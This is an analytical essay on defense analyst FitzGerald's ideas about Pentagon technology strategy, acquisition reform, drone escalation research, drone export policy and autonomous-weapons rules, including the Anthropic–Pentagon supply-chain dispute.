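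FitzGerald saw AI as one part of a technology portfolio, not a strategy by itself. *Future Foundry* lists the Third Offset's "building blocks", including autonomous deep learning systems and human-machine combat teaming, then adds quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields that the Pentagon might also need. FitzGerald and his co-authors thought the Pentagon could not safely bet on a handful of technologies.

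### Could the Pentagon manage it?

*Future Foundry* concedes that several objections are valid. The Pentagon might be unable to manage or pay for so many programs, or to work with new partners while supporting its old ones. New business models are hard to establish, and connecting all the data and software might not be feasible. The co-authors reply that earlier strategies required the United States to build the first nuclear weapon and to invent GPS and the internet.

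This is a weak reply. The atomic bomb project kept some options open by pursuing several routes to fissile material at once, but it had a single goal and a wartime budget. It doesn't show that a peacetime bureaucracy can run dozens of unrelated programs and close the bad ones in time. Each extra type of aircraft also needs its own spare parts, mechanics and training, which is partly why the Pentagon prefers a few all-purpose systems, according to The Diplomat.

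*Future Foundry* argued that its strategy need not raise the total budget, partly because it would reduce losses from overruns and canceled programs. It estimated the losses from cancellations at $58 billion to $116 billion for 1997 through 2015. That is an average of about $3 billion to $6 billion a year, or less than a tenth of the $66 billion research budget. The strategy could not recover all of that money, because it also allows for some projects to fail.

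Witnesses at the 2015 hearing had already given evidence both for many small programs and for a few big ones. FitzGerald asked the senators to encourage many more programs, each smaller and shorter. Ward supported him with the example of NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions of the 1990s. NASA flew sixteen for less than the cost of its Cassini mission to Saturn, and ten succeeded. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, wanted new programs to be much harder to start. He said that the Army had stuck with five big projects in the 1970s, including the Abrams tank and the Black Hawk helicopter, and was still using the results in combat. Augustine's example is closer to the Pentagon's problem, because an army has to supply and repair everything it fields, while NASA's small missions could succeed or fail separately. Ward's is the better guide for software and small drones, which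 are cheap to replace.

Carberry complained that the study covered why reform was needed and what it should involve, but did not clearly explain how to overcome inertia. FitzGerald and his co-authors partly agreed, writing that nothing in recent history suggested such a change was likely.

### Hasik's case against betting on AI

The most detailed criticism of the Third Offset came after FitzGerald had left CNAS. In *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018), James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, described the strategy as largely a bet on autonomy and AI, despite official denials. Work had said it drove him "crazy" when people reduced it to those two fields, but Hasik replied that Work's own speech in Brussels in April 2016 had been almost exclusively about them.

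Hasik doubted that the Third Offset Strategy suited the problem, because China's and Russia's advantages lay in numbers and in being close to the likely battlefields. Swarms of drones launched from long-range aircraft might help, but unless robots were permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific, distance would still favor China and Russia.

Hasik also asked whether the United States could keep a lead in AI over China, because commercial firms did much of the best work and China had access to the same commercial technology. Even success might backfire, because intelligent precision weapons could hurt the United States most, since its forces depend on big ports, air bases and aircraft carriers. Britain faced a similar problem when it launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, which made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany some hope of catching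 up. Hasik suggested relying more on proven strengths such as stealth, and considering a distant blockade of China's trade, which would need no technological leap.

FitzGerald and Hasik agreed that shared technology gives nobody a lasting lead and that new equipment needs new concepts. But Hasik wanted to concentrate on what the United States does well and China cannot do, while FitzGerald wanted to spread the risk across a portfolio. A portfolio protects the United States if AI disappoints, but it does not resolve Hasik's point about access, because China can assemble one too. *Future Foundry* asserts that only the United States has the wealth, industry and skilled forces to do so, but does not compare the two countries in any detail.

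### Reorganization and reform since 2016

Congress made the largest organizational change just as *Future Foundry* appeared. The defense authorization act signed in December 2016 abolished the Pentagon's top acquisition post and divided its work between two under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment. FitzGerald had mentioned the plan favorably in his June speech. He joined the committee's staff three months after the act became law, too late to draft the split as a Senate aide, but he helped carry it out after moving to the Pentagon.

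It is not clear that the split helped with the problem he cared about most. Research and acquisition now had separate chiefs, so a promising prototype had to move from one office to the other. In February 2024, William LaPlante, who then ran the acquisition half with a workforce of nearly 187,000, was still testifying on how to move new technology into use at scale (*Outpacing China*, LaPlante 2024).

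Congress had authorized a faster route, for projects meant to finish within five years, in the act that the president signed the week before FitzGerald's testimony. In January 2020, a year after he left the Pentagon, the department organized its buying into six pathways, including separate ones for urgent needs and software. This is close to *Future Foundry*'s call for different approaches to different products. But the legislation for the fast route came before his report, so the report can't have been its source.

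DIUx lasted, which he had not taken for granted. It dropped "Experimental" from its name, and by 2024 it had five offices and aimed to deliver prototypes within 12 to 24 months, according to CNAS (2024). One of the unit's officials said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that commercial firms were moving faster than the military in eleven of the fourteen technology areas the Pentagon tracks, including AI and autonomy. NDIA (2024), a defense industry association, reported that the unit now answered directly to the secretary of defense and that a House spending bill would give it a $1 billion "hedge portfolio". The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposed a small-scale form of optionality in which five acquisition offices could shift money among competing products.

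In 2025, reformers were still looking for ways around the normal procurement system. Northeastern University's *Strategic Edge* (2025) called for an "alternative pipeline" outside it. Senator Roger Wicker, who had attended the 2015 hearing, sought to reform the core system with his FORGED Act, and Congress included parts of it in the authorization act for 2026. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the existing program executive officers and have more freedom to make trade-offs among related programs.

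By June 2026, the Hudson Institute was calling AI arguably the Pentagon's top technology priority and saying that a new strategy for using private companies was beginning to show results in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former senior executive at Uber, told Defense Daily that the Army's goal of buying 90 percent commercial solutions was achievable in the long term. These reforms go further than anything FitzGerald saw in office, but a purchasing target does not yet amount to a portfolio, and commercial products alone would not meet his test of unique advantage.

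### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

FitzGerald believed that the Pentagon could attract commercial firms by offering hard problems, buying faster and leaving them free to sell elsewhere. The AI company Anthropic is a difficult case for this view. It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so slow sales and audits did not deter it. But Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

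The courts have disagreed on this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

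FitzGerald's point that the Pentagon is now one customer among many helps explain why a company would dare to set conditions. But his list of obstacles did not include disagreement over how the customer may use the product, which quicker contracts would not have settled. Most of his examples, such as tablets and processors, were also things the military could buy and then control. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, a problem that hardly arises with such hardware.

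## Drones, autonomy and human control

In 2013 China flew a drone toward the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The drone stayed outside Japanese airspace, and two crewed Japanese fighters escorted it away. Japan then warned that it would shoot down any drone that entered its airspace. China replied that it would treat a shootdown as an act of war, just as it would an attack on a crewed aircraft. FitzGerald described the incident on a February 2014 panel, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *The Future of American Warfighting* (2014). He thought governments would end up settling the rules "on the precipice of a conflict", which he considered the worst time to do it.

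The Proliferated Drones project took up this problem in 2015. FitzGerald and Scharre wrote the foreword to its first report, Sayler's (2015) technology primer *A World of Proliferated Drones*. They asked whether states would send drones across borders more readily than crewed aircraft, whether other states would be quicker to shoot drones down, and whether doing so was an act of war. They expected the answers to depend mainly on how people use and perceive drones, and less on the machines.

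That October, CNAS held a two-day war game in which four teams played twelve scenarios. Alexandra Sander's CNAS report *Game of Drones* says that teams took military action with drones where they might not have risked a pilot. States shot down intruding drones without hesitation and met little backlash. Escorting a drone away, as Japan had done, worked less well because nobody knew how to contact its operator. Sander also warned that drones gave the players more chances to misread each other.

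### The 2017 survey experiment

Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, put similar questions to many more people. Each respondent imagined that their own country, or a close ally, was in an important territorial dispute. The survey randomly assigned them to a version about drones or an otherwise identical one about crewed aircraft, so differences between the two groups should reflect the presence of a pilot. It asked whether they approved of three actions:

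- sending aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50 percent chance of losing them;
- shooting down aircraft that the other country had sent there;
- after the other country had shot down one of their own aircraft, shooting down its next military plane, crewed or not.

CNAS recruited 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It also found 656 "experts" through email, the web and social media. Nearly half of the experts had served in the military, and 46 percent had worked with drones professionally.

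Americans in the online sample were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, and more willing to shoot drones down. But only 23 percent would retaliate for a lost drone, compared with 64 percent for a crewed aircraft. The experts followed the same pattern. Their answers on retaliation were extremely close to the American public's, although whether an aircraft was crewed made less difference to their willingness to deploy it.

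The Indian respondents also preferred to send drones, but whether a pilot was aboard made no statistically significant difference to their approval of shooting down an intruder or of retaliating. They were also much more willing than either of the other groups to retaliate for a lost drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir had accustomed Indians to cross-border clashes, a plausible explanation that the survey did not test.

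### Two sets of figures

The published percentages conflict. The text on CNAS's project website gives figures for the American public only. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news summary from the military communications association AFCEA, gives different figures and does not specify who was surveyed.

| Action approved | Website: drone | Website: crewed | News summary: drone | News summary: crewed |
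|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | almost 52% | about 42% | almost 70% | 38% |
| Shoot down an intruder | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliate after a loss | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

The website's deployment figures are probably wrong. Its text says the gap on shooting down is "much smaller" than the gap on deployment, but it lists a gap of 27 points for shooting down and 10 for deployment. It also calls the deployment gap statistically significant, but with only about 130 Americans reading each version, a gap would have to be about 12 points to pass the usual test.

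The summary's gaps of 32 and 13 points fit the website's wording better, but they may still describe the experts or all respondents together, so the conflict is unresolved. The retaliation figures, which matter most for escalation, are nearly the same in both.

### Do drones make escalation less likely?

Horowitz and colleagues inferred that the spread of drones may bring more incursions and shootdowns, but that these incidents may not escalate into attacks on crewed aircraft. Even if each incident is less likely to escalate, a larger number of incidents could still lead to more escalation overall.

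A crude check is to treat the three approval rates as probabilities and multiply them. The website's figures give about 9 percent for a drone and 12 percent for a crewed aircraft, and the summary's give about 11 and 15 percent. The drone figure is lower both times, but not by much, and a government that flew drones far more often would cancel out the difference.

Respondents' approval of an action does not show how likely it is to happen. The Mechanical Turk samples were younger and more liberal than the general population, and the experts were people whom CNAS happened to reach. Random assignment makes the comparison between drones and crewed aircraft fairly sound within each sample, but it does not make the percentages representative of a country. Respondents also read only a few sentences about an imaginary dispute and had no responsibility for the result.

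The question on retaliation offered only one option, shooting down the next plane whether or not anyone was aboard. After the loss of a drone, that could mean killing a pilot. Some people who rejected that option might have approved of shooting down a drone in return, so the 23 percent probably understates support for retaliation of any kind.

In a result that got less attention, respondents who had served in the military were more likely than others to approve of retaliation for a lost drone, but no more likely to approve of it for a lost crewed aircraft. More hawkish respondents showed the same tendency. A government advised by such people during a crisis may be less restrained than the public.

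In a later study, *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked national security practitioners to plan a response after an adversary had shot down an American military aircraft. He ran the game several times with different players and randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew. The games, and a survey experiment with military officers, supported what he calls "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that leaders show more restraint after losing a drone because the loss makes them less angry and less eager to weaken the rival than losing a crewed aircraft would. This is better evidence than the CNAS survey on retaliation, because the players had to construct a response and explain it. It doesn't test whether drones cause more incidents, since every game began with a shootdown.

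Lin-Greenberg opens with two real cases from 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The responses differed sharply, though the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in a short time.

Other incidents fit less well. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then attacked 12 related targets in Syria, losing a crewed aircraft at the end of the mission, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. Here the country that shot down the drone was the one that escalated, a situation the CNAS survey did not cover.

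In September 2025 Russian drones crossed into Poland and NATO jets shot some of them down. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and its prime minister said the country was closer to war than at any time since the Second World War (CNAS 2025). The 2017 survey would lead one to expect the incursion and the shootdowns, but the political alarm shows that an incident involving drones can still be dangerous even though they carry no pilot.

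### Selling armed drones to allies

In his Senate testimony of December 2015, FitzGerald objected that the United States could not sell armed Predators to Jordan, an ally, because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit exports of missiles and large drones. China was offering Jordan its own drones instead.

He accepted that such a refusal might once have prevented proliferation. But with many countries selling drones, he thought it mostly had drawbacks. American firms would become less competitive, rivals would build arms relationships with American allies, allied forces would find it harder to operate together, and Washington would have less influence over how others used drones.

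His supporting evidence was uneven. He told the senators that Israel had supplied over 60 percent of the world's drones since 1985 and the United States 24 percent. His footnote cites an article on Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian news site, whose headline refers to a share of global drone exports, which would leave out drones that countries build for themselves, including the large American fleet. CNAS (2024) confirms that Israel and the United States long dominated the military drone market, but that does not establish his percentages.

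FitzGerald also cited the Indian Army's rejection of the Raven, a small American drone, for not being "futuristic" enough. According to the headline in his footnote, the United States had offered India the Raven, so the example shows a customer turning down a product, not a rule preventing a sale.

FitzGerald was right about Jordan. *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), the closing report of the CNAS project, states that by June 2017 China had supplied Jordan with the CH-4, a drone comparable to the American Reaper. FitzGerald had left by then and was not an author, but the acknowledgments credit him with leading the project and supplying many of the ideas.

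The closing report made his case more carefully, proposing that the United States treat drones more like ordinary aircraft and sell them to close partners who agreed to conditions such as obeying international law. The Obama administration had already put similar conditions into its February 2015 export policy. The report also conceded that the United States could still slow the spread of sensitive features, including stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy.

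Supporters of stricter controls can reply that the supply of drones still affects wars, even if no single country can stop it. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power center, concluded that politically motivated supplies of military drones had contributed to instability and escalation in Libya and the Caucasus. A buyer's promise to use drones properly is also hard to enforce after delivery.

The history of the market partly supports both sides. According to CNAS, the United States and Israel used their dominance to regulate the spread of drones, which rose sharply after China, Turkey and Iran began selling them. Restraint therefore seems to have worked while there were few sellers. By 2015 FitzGerald had the better argument about basic armed drones, but he offered no evidence for his claim that selling drones brings influence over how they are used.

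American policy has since moved a long way toward FitzGerald's position. The first Trump administration made direct commercial sales of drones easier in 2018, and in 2020 it relaxed its reading of the missile agreement for drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour. In June 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to promote drone exports. That September the State Department said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft, which is close to what the CNAS project recommended eight years earlier.

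### What FitzGerald said about autonomous weapons

FitzGerald's fullest remarks on autonomous weapons are from the 2014 panel, where he began by complaining that the debate about "killer robots" was confused. The drones people were arguing about had remote pilots. He thought they were contentious because American policy was to use them against irregular fighters, often outside war zones and at some risk to civilians. He pointed out that hardly anyone had objected when drones hit tanks in Libya.

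He would have welcomed a debate about autonomous weapons before they reached the battlefield, though he said this almost never happens with new technology. He called human accountability the central problem and asked where to put the human "in the loop", meaning the point at which a person must take part in the decision. He suggested three possibilities without choosing among them: a person might pull the trigger, a person might choose the target, or programmers might represent human judgment in the code. The last differs greatly from the others because nobody would need to review an individual attack.

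FitzGerald believed that private and foreign investment would make autonomous systems "a done deal" and that only the timing was uncertain. Parts of the Pentagon were resisting them, but he expected those parts to give in when an operational need arose, perhaps an air battle that the Air Force could not win or an enemy that used autonomous systems in large numbers.

Cost was a large part of FitzGerald's reasoning. He compared one F-22, which he priced at $187 million, with a swarm of 200 simple drones at $1,000 each, or $200,000 in total. (There are also 187 F-22s, so he may have confused the price with the number of aircraft.) The price difference explains why cheap drones attract a weaker country, but a $1,000 drone would struggle to reach a fighter at altitude, so the comparison is little help in predicting how such a fight would go.

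An audience member asked what would restrain countries from using force once it became cheap and precise. FitzGerald answered that the spread of advanced weapons might deter intervention by making it costlier to send forces abroad. But he added that taking money and lives out of the calculation probably "creates incentives" for more conflicts. This last point, made two years before the survey, is close to the survey's finding on deployment.

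FitzGerald called ethics "the challenge for our time on this issue" and wanted more work on values, law and concepts of operation. But he took no position on whether to ban autonomous weapons or require human control over each attack. The remark in *Game Changers* about fully autonomous combat missions was not a recommendation. The Proliferated Drones reports he worked on dealt mainly with remotely flown aircraft and how countries would respond to them.

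The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they could decide to use lethal force with no human in the loop.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

When FitzGerald spoke, the Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had signed Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, and Scharre had led the working group that drafted it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. It requires that such weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use force. It does not prohibit any particular weapon or specify how much judgment is appropriate.

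The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, FitzGerald's other co-author on the survey, had told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's basic approach remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new version added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. There is no record that FitzGerald worked on either version.

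A larger change to the directive may be coming. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth, worried that a hasty revision might shorten testing or limit the human judgment that the directive protects. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that senators were advancing their own rules. The 90 days ran out on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.
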